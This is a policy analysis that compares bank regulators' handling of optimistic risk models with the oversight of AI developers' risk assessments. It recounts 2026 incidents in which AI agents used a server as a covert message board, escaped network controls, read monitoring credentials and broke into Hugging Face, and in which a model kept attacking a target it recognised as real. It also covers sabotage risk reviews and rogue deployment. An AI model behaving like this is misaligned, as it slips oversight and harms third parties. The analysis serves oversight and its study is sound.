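Sizova found that, for 17 banks from 2002 to 2019, exceptions increased required capital by an average of about $11 million a quarter. Five of the banks never faced an increase, while Morgan Stanley had the highest average, at nearly $50 million. From late 2013, eleven of the banks disclosed how changes to their models had altered their capital requirements. Switching to a looser model lowered the requirement by more than $125 million on average. Sizova infers that most of the deterrence must come from what supervisors do beyond applying the multiplier.

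She also tested whether exceptions led banks to adopt stricter models, as the Basel Committee intended. The banks disclosed 252 model changes, 146 of which lowered their capital requirements. Only Deutsche Bank, Société Générale and Toronto-Dominion tightened their models more often than they loosened them. In her 2022 draft, each additional exception over the past year made a bank 10 percentage points less likely to change its model in a given quarter, and 4 points less likely to adopt a stricter one.

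These estimates are fragile. A bank's choice of model affects how many exceptions it has, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Sizova therefore used only the variation in exceptions that she could predict from two outside factors, the volatility of the American stock market and the number of enforcement powers each bank's supervisor had. The method is valid only if these factors affect a bank's choice of model through exceptions alone, which is hard to accept because a powerful supervisor can order a new model directly and a volatile market is itself a reason to adopt one. In a 2021 draft, which used slightly different banks and data ending in 2016, Sizova found the opposite, a small increase in switches to stricter models. The figures on the size of the penalties do not depend on this method and are much more reliable.

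### Softer methods within the rules

A bank can lower its reported risk without breaking any rule, because the regulator leaves much of the modelling to the bank. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, examined three modelling choices at 17 banks between 2002 and 2019. A bank can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many random market movements, or replay past movements. It can calculate the ten-day loss directly, or multiply the one-day loss by the square root of ten. It can also use more than the one year of past data that the rules require.

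| More cautious choice | Reported VaR | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Ten-day loss scaled up from one day | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| More than one year of past data | 50% higher | 38% more |

The increase in exceptions in the last row came mainly from 2008 and 2009, when pre-crisis data led the models to underestimate risk. The other two choices raised reported risk and reduced the number of exceptions, as a supervisor would want.

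Banks with little equity were about 30 percent less likely to make the cautious choices. Mariathasan and colleagues also found that the softer methods made no economically significant difference to a bank's chance of incurring the multiplier's extra charge. A bank's multiplier rises only once it has five exceptions in a year, and the average bank had 0.35 a quarter, so outside a crisis it could use a method that allowed a few more and stay comfortably below five. In the article's 2026 version, Merrouche and colleagues add that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

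The main weakness of this evidence is that banks seldom change their methods. Only one bank in the sample changed the length of its data, so most of the evidence comes from comparing banks that may differ in other ways. A bank might also avoid Monte Carlo simulation because it is harder to run and interpret. The 10 percent figure, which allows for lasting differences between banks and for common shocks, is only weakly significant. The link with low equity is harder to explain without deliberate under-reporting, though a bank with little equity may also have too few modellers.

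### Loans, where no multiplier applies

For loans, almost the only threat is what the supervisor might do. Under Basel II, a bank with an approved model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Supervisors have no daily count of exceptions for loans, and the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs poorly, as Plosser and Santos (2014) note in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*.

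Several banks often share a large corporate loan, known as a syndicated loan, and each makes its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Since the borrower is the same, the estimates ought to agree. Plosser and Santos compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 American loan facilities between 2010 and 2013, measuring each against the median for the same loan in the same quarter. Individual banks' estimates ranged, on average, from 25 percent below the median to 69 percent above it.

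The banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default. On average, a bank's estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point by which its main capital ratio was lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between estimates from weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about 1 percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that a gap of this size could raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third.

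Plosser and Santos tested whether a bank gave low estimates because it was generally bold, or because it joined only loans it considered safe. The pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself over time and when they accounted for how selective it was. The gap was wider for loans that mattered more to the bank's capital and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates from weakly capitalised banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, the version published in 2018, reports the same pattern.

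However, the median of the banks' estimates may itself be wrong, so the study can show that some banks were more optimistic than others about the same borrower, but not which of them were right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements.

Evidence on actual defaults comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), which studied the introduction of internal models in Germany from 2007, with data to 2012. Large banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system one at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. For a while, therefore, a firm might have one loan whose capital requirement depended on the lending bank's estimate of the firm's chance of default, and another from a bank that was still waiting for approval and using the standardised approach. Both banks estimated the firm's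 chance of default, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement by making a low estimate.

Banks' estimates of default risk were lower for loans under internal models, and less accurate. The estimates they used for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. This shortfall appeared in every year of the study, in both the recovery and the downturn, so a single unexpected recession cannot explain it. It was larger where a small cut in the estimate would save the most capital, and where the rules let the bank supply more of the inputs. In the version published in 2022, Behn and colleagues report that banks with more to gain from understating risk understated it more.

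Banks reported lower risk on the loans under internal models than on their other loans but charged higher interest rates on them, so someone at the banks apparently knew that these loans were risky. Banks can also charge more when they have little competition, which weakens this inference. But weak competition doesn't explain why the risk estimates were least accurate where the capital saving was greatest.

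The German study's weakest point is that banks did not assign loans to the two systems at random. They began with the portfolios they knew best and had the most data on. But this should have made the first models more accurate than the later ones, so the true effect may be larger than the estimate.

### Supervisors who look harder

A regulator can respond to weak penalties by assigning more supervisors, and there is some evidence that this helps. Sizova found that in countries with more supervisors per bank, banks not already subject to a higher multiplier reported higher risk and had fewer exceptions after a change of model. For banks already subject to one, more hours of training for supervisors seemed to help. Mariathasan and colleagues found that where there were more supervisors, banks with little equity chose much the same methods as banks with plenty, and the paper's charts suggest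 that these were the stricter methods.

Mariathasan and colleagues also looked at model changes that needed a supervisor's approval. Banks with little equity were 12 to 14 percent less likely to obtain approval for a stricter model, but no more likely than other banks to obtain approval for a looser one. The researchers take this as a sign that supervisors were turning down these banks' requests for looser models. However, the data include only approvals, so the same pattern would appear if these banks had seldom requested looser models.

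The figures on supervisory staff come from a World Bank survey of national authorities. Seventeen banks in a handful of countries provide few independent comparisons, and Canada and Switzerland differ in many ways besides the size of their supervisory staff.

Requiring more detailed reports looks less promising. In 2013, American regulators began to require them from banks with large trading operations. Sizova found that American banks then had about 1.5 times as many exceptions, while the risk they reported fell by some 35 percent compared with banks elsewhere. Sizova thinks the added complexity gave banks more room to misreport. The banks may have been reducing their trading at the time, which would explain the lower reported risk but not the additional exceptions. However, the sample contains only six American banks, and new rules after the financial crisis had changed a lot else for them.

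### Conservative figures in calm years

In calm markets, banks seem to have overstated their trading risk. Begley and colleagues report that Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) found conservative VaR figures at six large American banks between 1998 and 2000. Begley and colleagues found the same pattern in their own sample, where banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, about a seventh of what an accurate model would produce, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. From 2007 to 2009, the average was 1.52.

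A defender of the penalties can claim the calm years as a success. Banks can hold less capital if they report less risk, yet for years these banks reported more risk than they had to. Begley and colleagues suggest that a bank in the green zone wants to stay there, so it leaves a margin for bad luck. If so, the threat of penalties was strong enough to make banks too cautious.

Another explanation is the way banks build their models. A model that uses one to three years of past prices will overstate risk when markets have recently become calmer, and understate it when they have recently become more turbulent. It would produce few exceptions after a crisis and many at the start of the next one, whatever the bank intended. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the averages alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

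A low count of exceptions is also weak evidence of honesty. If a bank's model overstates risk by 40 percent because of old data, the bank can cut the result by 20 percent and its VaR will still be too high. The bank saves capital, and the count of exceptions doesn't reveal the cut.

The findings from calm years are consistent with the studies of banks short of capital. When a bank has capital to spare and investors are willing to supply more, the gain from optimism (G in the inequality) is small, and a modest threat may outweigh it. When equity falls and nobody wants to buy bank shares, G rises sharply. The penalty stays the same and comes later, when capital may be cheaper. Such penalties would deter banks in most years but fail when regulators most need accurate figures.

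### From penalties to revocation

None of these studies measures how much the threat of revocation deterred banks from understating risk. Most compare banks that had different amounts to gain from understating risk but faced roughly the same threat. If the banks with more to gain understated risk by more, the threat did not fully offset the gain. But the threat may still have reduced understatement, since a bank that understated its VaR by 20 percent might have understated it by 50 percent if it had been sure of keeping its model.

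A direct test would need variation in the threat of revocation. A bank that moves from the yellow zone into the red zone may lose approval for its model, but Begley and colleagues chose not to use this boundary as a test. They had only 29 observations in the red group, and the incentives there conflict. The multiplier cannot rise any further, which removes one reason to avoid another exception, but the bank may worry that the regulator is about to withdraw approval. In their broader analysis, low equity had no clearly different effect on red banks than on green ones. With so few observations, that result is consistent with either a strong fear of revocation or none.

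The German study comes closest to having a comparison group, the loans under the standardised approach, but a bank had nothing to gain from optimistic risk estimates on those loans. They are therefore weak evidence of how a bank would behave if it could gain from such estimates and faced no threat of a penalty. The study also follows portfolios as they obtain approval, and a bank that is about to lose approval might behave differently.

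A better test would compare banks that would lose a lot if they had to use the standardised approach with banks that would lose little. If the threat deters, the banks with more to lose should report more accurately, unless they also gain more from optimism. They usually do, because the bank whose model saves the most capital also has the most to lose. A later Basel reform limits both the gain and the loss. According to Mariathasan and colleagues, it stops a bank's own risk weights from falling below 72.5 percent of the standardised ones. A bank at that limit gains nothing from further optimism, and losing its model would raise its risk weights by at most 38 percent.

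*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of the field, favours simpler rules combined with strong equity requirements. The evidence reasonably supports that position, since banks understated risk most where they gained most from it, and simpler rules would reduce that gain. There is less support for the stronger claim that threatening to withdraw a model is useless. Banks in these studies had little reason to expect a regulator to do it, so their conduct is poor evidence of how they would respond to a regulator who withdrew models.

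## How and when an optimistic AI risk assessment comes to light

A bank supervisor can find out within a year that a trading model is too optimistic by counting the days when losses exceed the model's estimate. AI developers produce no comparable evidence. They tend to rate the risk of a catastrophe in words such as "low" or "very low", and a year without a catastrophe is consistent with either. A regulator would have to learn of an optimistic assessment from an incident, an outside review, an employee, a later test or the developer itself.

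### What each source of information can miss

An incident is strong evidence that a risk assessment was optimistic, but a regulator learns little from a few years without one. Suppose a developer claims that its chance of a serious breach is 1 in 100 a year, and the regulator thinks the true figure is equally likely to be that or 1 in 10. A breach in the first year would raise the probability of the higher figure from 50 percent to about 91 percent. A year without a breach would lower it only to about 48 percent, and ten years without one would lower it to about 28 percent.

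The regulator may also never hear of the incident. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released model attracts user reports, press coverage and outside research, while a model used only inside the company does not. California's law requires developers to report incidents within 15 days and New York's within 72 hours. But a developer can report only the incidents it recognises, and neither law provides for independent verification.

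Sources disagree about when the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that it begins only when a company puts a model on the market, which would exclude the unreleased OpenAI model that carried out most of the breach. Kwon and Casper read the Act and its code of practice together as requiring such reports throughout a model's life.

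An outside reviewer can find faults that the developer has missed or played down, but the developer usually sets the terms of the review. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to analyse its agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings that OpenAI's staff had received in May and June.

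Employees can reveal what a company chose to leave out. Kwon and Casper note that California's law protects some of them from retaliation and New York's does not. But employees can't report a danger they haven't understood, and OpenAI's engineers were in that position in May. The closest case to whistleblowing in the 2026 record is an outside tip that Anthropic received in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic then confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use its models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which had been exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the account became public only in August.

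Later tests can show that earlier ones underestimated a model's abilities. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of how Anthropic rated the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, suggests that the company may have given the model too little computing time to show its abilities. It compares the price of a million tokens (fragments of text) from the related Fable 5.1, $50, with the $150 to $250 an hour that a research scientist costs. Anthropic could check this cheaply by running the same test for longer. However, The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register any gain when a model improves, so repeating those would reveal nothing.

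### Developers' ratings and outside reviews

Most of the published ratings that outsiders have reviewed are Anthropic's. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but thought that Claude Opus 4 might be using a kind of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal.

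In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed with the rating, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on models automating research and development, and this time it objected to the evidence. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

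| Review | Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not fully negligible | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Agreed, but found some supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low | Agreed, but only because of later evidence |

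METR's agreement gives a regulator limited reassurance because it relied partly on hindsight. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have those weeks of experience. Anthropic's research rating was therefore optimistic when published, given the evidence the company presented, even though the conclusion seems to have been correct.

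In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior people at the company had argued on both sides.

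METR also gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This is consistent with a "very low" rating for the risk of catastrophe, since a few agents running unnoticed could fall far short of one.

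Together, the reviews suggest that Anthropic's assessments have been somewhat optimistic, more about the quality of their evidence than in their conclusions. The reviews reveal little about other developers. A company that publishes and corrects its ratings gives critics more to find than one that publishes nothing, so judging developers by how many errors they admit would penalise the more open ones.

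The ratings are hard to check even in retrospect, because "very low" is not quantified and the categories can change. According to The Next Web, Anthropic used to apply its threshold for novel weapons to AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. It now applies the threshold to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help such people but says they do not meet the new threshold. A regulator comparing ratings from before and after the change could mistake the new definition for a drop in risk.

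### Three failures and how long they lasted

The detection lag can be measured for three failures disclosed in 2026. The dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and, for the contractor platforms, The Next Web.

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Anthropic's contractor platforms |
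|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Network controls would contain the agents | The test environment had no internet access | The platforms needed no separate risk assessment |
| Failure began | May 2026 | April 2026 | May 2025 |
| First sign | Staff saw unauthorised internet access around 26 May | Transcripts showed it, but nobody had read them | None logged, because the logging was off |
| Recognition | 20 July | 23–24 July | April 2026, when the gap ended |
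| Disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 14 August |

The clearest case of an optimistic rating is the "very low" rating for weapons risk that Anthropic published in February 2026, which did not take into account the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on those platforms for eleven months, and the gap was still open when Anthropic published the rating. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic now says the risk in February was "low".

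Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it reviewed the transcripts. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff read the remaining 62. The rating was too low even though nobody seems to have been harmed, so a regulator that waited for harm before questioning an assessment would have missed the error. The error was an omission, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate, but it still lowered the reported risk.

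OpenAI's failure began as a lack of knowledge but became harder to excuse as staff saw more of what its agents were doing. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a task that required internet access, and it tried and failed to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the help of notes that agents had left for one another on the server, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to agents using the server as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

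The server went down late on 4 July, and the next day responders found an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's staff connected the attack to the agents on 20 July, after a separate alert had led them to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

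In early May, OpenAI's assessment was probably incomplete rather than optimistic, because the company had little evidence that its controls were inadequate. By 7 July, it had a good deal of such evidence. The decision to resume looks optimistic on that evidence, although OpenAI had closed the known routes and the agents then used a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet appreciate the significance of the message board, which suggests neglect or sincere error more than deliberate understatement. These were also quick operational judgements, so a regulator that examined only formal risk reports would probably never have seen them.

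The agents could also have interfered with OpenAI's ability to detect them. The Next Web reports that they read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Anthropic's evaluation incidents look more like a failure to check. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left access open. In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found all three within a day or so by reviewing 141,006 runs. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

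Anthropic already had the evidence in its files. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts and that its monitoring had overlooked third-party evaluations in particular. It also accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The optimistic assumption that the environment was sealed therefore resulted from neglect. It is less clear whether the incidents also disproved Anthropic's published rating, because that rating concerned catastrophes.

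Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents, and asked whether the company could confirm that there were only three. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the count later rose to four. Casar has a point about the company's monitoring, but the episode also shows how one developer's disclosure can make discovery more likely at another. A regulator that learned of a failure at one company could ask every other company to search for the same failure.

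In all three cases, people recognized the failure within a year. A developer that discounts the future at 15 percent a year would give a penalty eleven months away about 88 percent of the weight of an immediate one, so delay alone would hardly have weakened a threat of revocation. But these cases include only failures that people found, which left transcripts, server logs or a victim who noticed.

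### Failures that may take years to surface

The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, might leave no such trace. The developer still has its own copy, and the thief has good reason to keep quiet. An assessment that the weights were secure could look correct until somebody found the stolen copy in use, perhaps after the developer had stopped selling the model.

A model's help with a weapons project could stay hidden for just as long. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could use a model for one step of a project without anyone finding out for years. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes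 misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, but only by actors the company had observed, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

Bank loans have a similar but milder problem. Suppose a bank with 1,000 loans reports that 1 percent will default each year when the true figure is 1.5 percent, a gap at the lower end of what Behn and colleagues found in Germany. The supervisor expects 10 defaults in the first year and sees about 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. After four years, it expects 40 and sees about 60, which chance would rarely produce if the loans defaulted independently. But loans often default together, so the supervisor may need more years of data, and the bank can blame the economy for the extra defaults.

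A bank's loan defaults eventually show whether it understated its risk, because each default has a date and a borrower. An AI model's contribution to a weapons project could be harder to establish, because the project might draw on several companies' models, published research and its own scientists' knowledge. Each developer could argue that its model made no difference, and investigators might lack the records to prove otherwise. The same dispute could follow the theft of a model's weights if the thief had altered the model.

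A long delay before a failure comes to light reduces the expected penalty by more than time discounting alone. Suppose an executive discounts the future at 15 percent a year and has a 20 percent chance each year of leaving the company. If a failure comes to light after seven years, discounting alone reduces $1 of loss to about 38 cents. The executive has only a 21 percent chance of still being there, so if the loss falls only on whoever manages the company at that time, the expected loss drops to about 8 cents. An even chance that nobody can establish the cause reduces it to 4 cents. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a threat that works on a company's long-term owners may have no effect on the people who sign its assessments.

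Newer models will also have replaced the one assessed by the time the optimistic assessment comes to light. Anthropic took about six months to correct its February weapons rating, and by then it had released newer models. Withdrawing a developer's permission to assess a model that few customers still use would have little effect on the developer. A regulator could avoid this by attaching the permission to the developer's method of assessment, as bank supervisors attach permission to a bank's model for valuing many trades. The developer would then argue that it had changed its method too, which would probably be true after seven years.

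### Deferred pay, clawback and personal liability

One remedy for delay is to defer executives' bonuses. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries have required banks to hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for some years, during which the bank can cancel them. An AI developer might likewise hold back the bonus that an executive earns by releasing a model on time. If the risk assessment proved too optimistic, the developer could then cancel the bonus even if the executive had left the company.

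Deferral can also cancel the effect of discounting. If the bonus and the possible penalty both arrive in five years, the executive discounts them equally, so only the chance of losing the money matters. But cancelling the bonus alone does not deter optimism. Suppose an optimistic assessment brings a $2 million bonus, and the regulator has a 1 in 4 chance of discovering the optimism and cancelling the bonus within five years. The executive still expects to receive $1.5 million on average. To remove the incentive, the company would also have to hold back more than $6 million of pay that the executive would have earned anyway, and cancel it if the optimism were discovered.

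Deferring pay for five years has no effect if a failure surfaces in the sixth, and a holding period of ten or fifteen years would be hard to impose on people who can easily find other work. If the deferred pay is in shares of a fast-growing AI company, an executive might gain more from an early release than the deferral puts at risk. Deferring a fixed amount of cash would avoid that problem.

Clawback, or demanding back money a company has already paid, could reach further into the past. It deters less per dollar, because the executive has already had use of the money and gives less weight to the chance of having to return it. The money may also be hard to collect, since a former executive may have spent it and will probably contest the claim, and the company may be reluctant to argue in court that its own assessment was bad.

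Executives who are personally liable remain so after they leave, and they can lose more than their pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each consequential decision should have a named person responsible for it, so that responsibility is not obscured by a committee. That person would have to be senior, and the company could not replace them to hide who was responsible. This would address the problem of executives leaving, but it would not help a court decide whether a particular model had contributed to a weapon.

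Liability for bad outcomes would also frighten careful executives, who might order fewer tests or refuse to sign a reasonable assessment. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

### Judging the assessment instead of its outcome

A regulator can avoid most of the delay by judging how well an assessment was done. METR published its review of Anthropic's February sabotage report 29 days after the date of the version it reviewed. It found weak claims without needing an incident of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as evidence. If a regulator could revoke a permission because the assessment was not done competently, the detection lag would be weeks or months, even for a danger that would take ten years to appear.

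Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that such a review should ask whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critic alone. A decision that met these standards would be defensible even if it turned out badly. Under their scheme, OpenAI would have had to record who decided on 27 June that the evaluation could continue, what the responders had found and whether anyone had objected. A regulator could then have judged the decision without first settling how much it contributed to the breach.

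A regulator could also check a developer's assessment without relying on outcomes. Plosser and Santos compared several banks' estimates for the same borrower. Similarly, a regulator could give one AI model to several evaluators and compare their findings with the developer's. A developer that repeatedly reported less risk than the evaluators would need to explain why. However, the evaluators, like the banks, might all make the same mistake.

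The main weakness of reviewing a developer's work is that the reviewer sees only what the developer thought to include. METR's May review covered the section on automated research, so the missing weapons filters were outside its scope. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some power over the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not demanded one for the August report. Developers could also learn to write more persuasive reports without improving their tests, much as banks chose more lenient modelling methods that the rules allowed.

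A regulator could reduce these problems by setting the review's scope itself and checking facts as well as arguments. Testing Irregular's environment for internet access before the evaluations began could have revealed that it was open. The regulator could also require developers to keep complete transcripts, since Anthropic could search the contractors' exchanges afterwards only because the raw text had survived. Better models will make such searches easier, so a developer could no longer assume that an overlooked failure would stay undiscovered.

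A regulator that judged the work would still have to punish a developer before anyone had been harmed, and sometimes when the developer's conclusion was correct. If the regulator shared METR's view of Anthropic's research rating, it would have good grounds for revoking the company's permission to assess that risk, but it could not cite a victim if the company objected.

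## When bank regulators held back, and what it cost

A regulator with good evidence against a firm still has to decide whether to act on it. The probability that it acts is q in the inequality, and the best evidence on q comes from failing banks. Closing or taking over an insolvent bank is much harsher than withdrawing approval of its risk model, but regulators have had hundreds of occasions to do it, and economists have estimated the cost of delay.

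### Why a promise to be strict is hard to keep

*Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015) traces the commitment problem to the two purposes of a bank rule. Before a crisis, the rule gives the bank a reason to be careful. Once the bank is in trouble, the rule serves as a punishment, and enforcing it hurts the regulator and the public as well as the bank. A regulator who weighs only the harm at that point will often choose not to enforce the rule, and banks know this when they decide how careful to be. Even a regulator who cared only about the public's welfare would sometimes be tempted to break its promise to enforce the rule.

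*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models what happens when several banks may fail at once. In the model, two banks each lend to one of two industries. The government insures the deposits, so it must pay depositors when a bank fails, but it can recover some of that money by selling the bank's business. Outside investors lack a banker's skills, so only another bank can get the full value out of the business.

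In a hypothetical example, a failed bank's business is worth $60 million to another bank and $40 million to outsiders. Each dollar that the government must raise at short notice costs the economy an extra 25 cents, for instance because higher taxes discourage work.

- If one bank fails, the other buys it. The buyer only has to match the outsiders' $40 million, so it makes a profit of $20 million. The failed bank's owners get nothing, and the business stays with someone who can run it.
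- If both banks fail, only outsiders can buy them, and selling to outsiders wastes $20 million of value per bank. Rescuing a bank avoids that waste but gives up the $40 million from the sale. Finding that money elsewhere costs an extra $10 million. The rescue is cheaper, so the regulator rescues both banks.
- The owners can foresee this when they choose an industry. Suppose each bank has a 10 percent chance of failing. If they lend to different industries whose fortunes are unrelated, both fail 1 percent of the time, and each has a 9 percent chance of being the only survivor. If they lend to the same industry, they fail together 10 percent of the time and neither ever survives alone. By choosing the same industry, a bank swaps a 9 percent chance of a $20 million profit for an extra 9 percent chance of a rescue worth up to $60 million.

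Both banks therefore choose the same industry, which makes a double failure ten times as likely. The regulator could prevent this by taking more than two-thirds of the shares in any bank it rescued, since the owners would then keep less than $20 million. But owners with a small stake may run the bank for their own benefit. If they need at least half the profits to run it properly, a rescue leaves them $30 million and they still gain by choosing the same industry. The regulator's only other option is to promise to sell both banks to outsiders. When the time came, selling would cost $20 million a bank instead of $10 million, so the owners would not believe the promise.

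Acharya and Yorulmazer also consider banks of different sizes. A large bank gains from being different from small banks because it can buy them when they fail. A small bank usually cannot buy a large one, so it does better by copying it. They cite a study which found that, before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984, American regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large banks when lending to poorer countries.

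The model is about rescues, but its reasoning also applies to revocation if the regulator finds it harder to punish many firms than one. In that case, q falls as more firms are at fault, so a firm that shares its rivals' optimistic assumption is safer than one that makes a mistake alone. Firms that use the same methods for innocent reasons would be protected too. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had reached the internet from test environments meant to prevent it. A regulator with the power to revoke would have had to decide in the same month whether to use it against two leading developers.

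### How a weak threat creates more cases

Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022), in *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game*, study an earlier stage, when several banks are short of capital but still open. The supervisor asks the owners to put in more money. If they refuse, the supervisor can either recapitalise the bank itself, which takes control away from the owners, or leave the bank alone and hope it recovers. The owners would rather not put in more money, because some of it would cover losses that limited liability lets them leave to creditors or the deposit insurance fund.

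Suppose that repairing a bank costs its owners $1 million and that they lose $4 million if the supervisor intervenes. They will repair the bank only if they think the chance of intervention is at least 1 in 4. Suppose also that 100 banks are short of capital. Each intervention takes more money and causes more political trouble than the last, but each additional weak bank adds more to the damage from a future crisis. Balancing the two, the supervisor tolerates 10 weak banks and intervenes at half of the weak banks beyond those 10.

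If all 100 banks held out, the supervisor would step in at 45, so many owners would prefer to repair. If only 12 held out, it would step in at one, and more owners would take the risk. The numbers settle at 20 banks holding out and 5 interventions, or 1 in 4. The table compares this supervisor with two that have more to lose by intervening and therefore tolerate more weak banks.

| Weak banks the supervisor tolerates | Banks repaired by their owners | Banks where the supervisor steps in | Banks left weak |
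|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The most reluctant supervisor intervenes four times as often as the least reluctant one and still leaves four times as many banks weak. Its reluctance discourages owners from repairing their banks, and it then has to intervene because so many are weak. If a supervisor were certain to intervene at every weak bank, every owner would repair and it would never have to intervene. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how strict a supervisor is. The same would apply to revocations, since a regulator might never revoke either because its threat deters developers or because it is unwilling to carry the threat out.

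In this version of the model, each owner who repairs makes it safer for the others to hold out, because the supervisor has fewer weak banks to worry about. Martynova and colleagues find that the effect can reverse when the cost of intervening rises very steeply or the supervisor has limited capacity. Suppose the supervisor who tolerates 10 weak banks has enough staff to step in at only 10 more. Once more than 40 banks hold out, the chance of intervention drops below 1 in 4, and the remaining owners stop repairing too. The supervisor ends up with 100 weak banks and steps in at 10. With the same staff and costs, 80 of the owners would have repaired their banks if they had expected the others to do the same.

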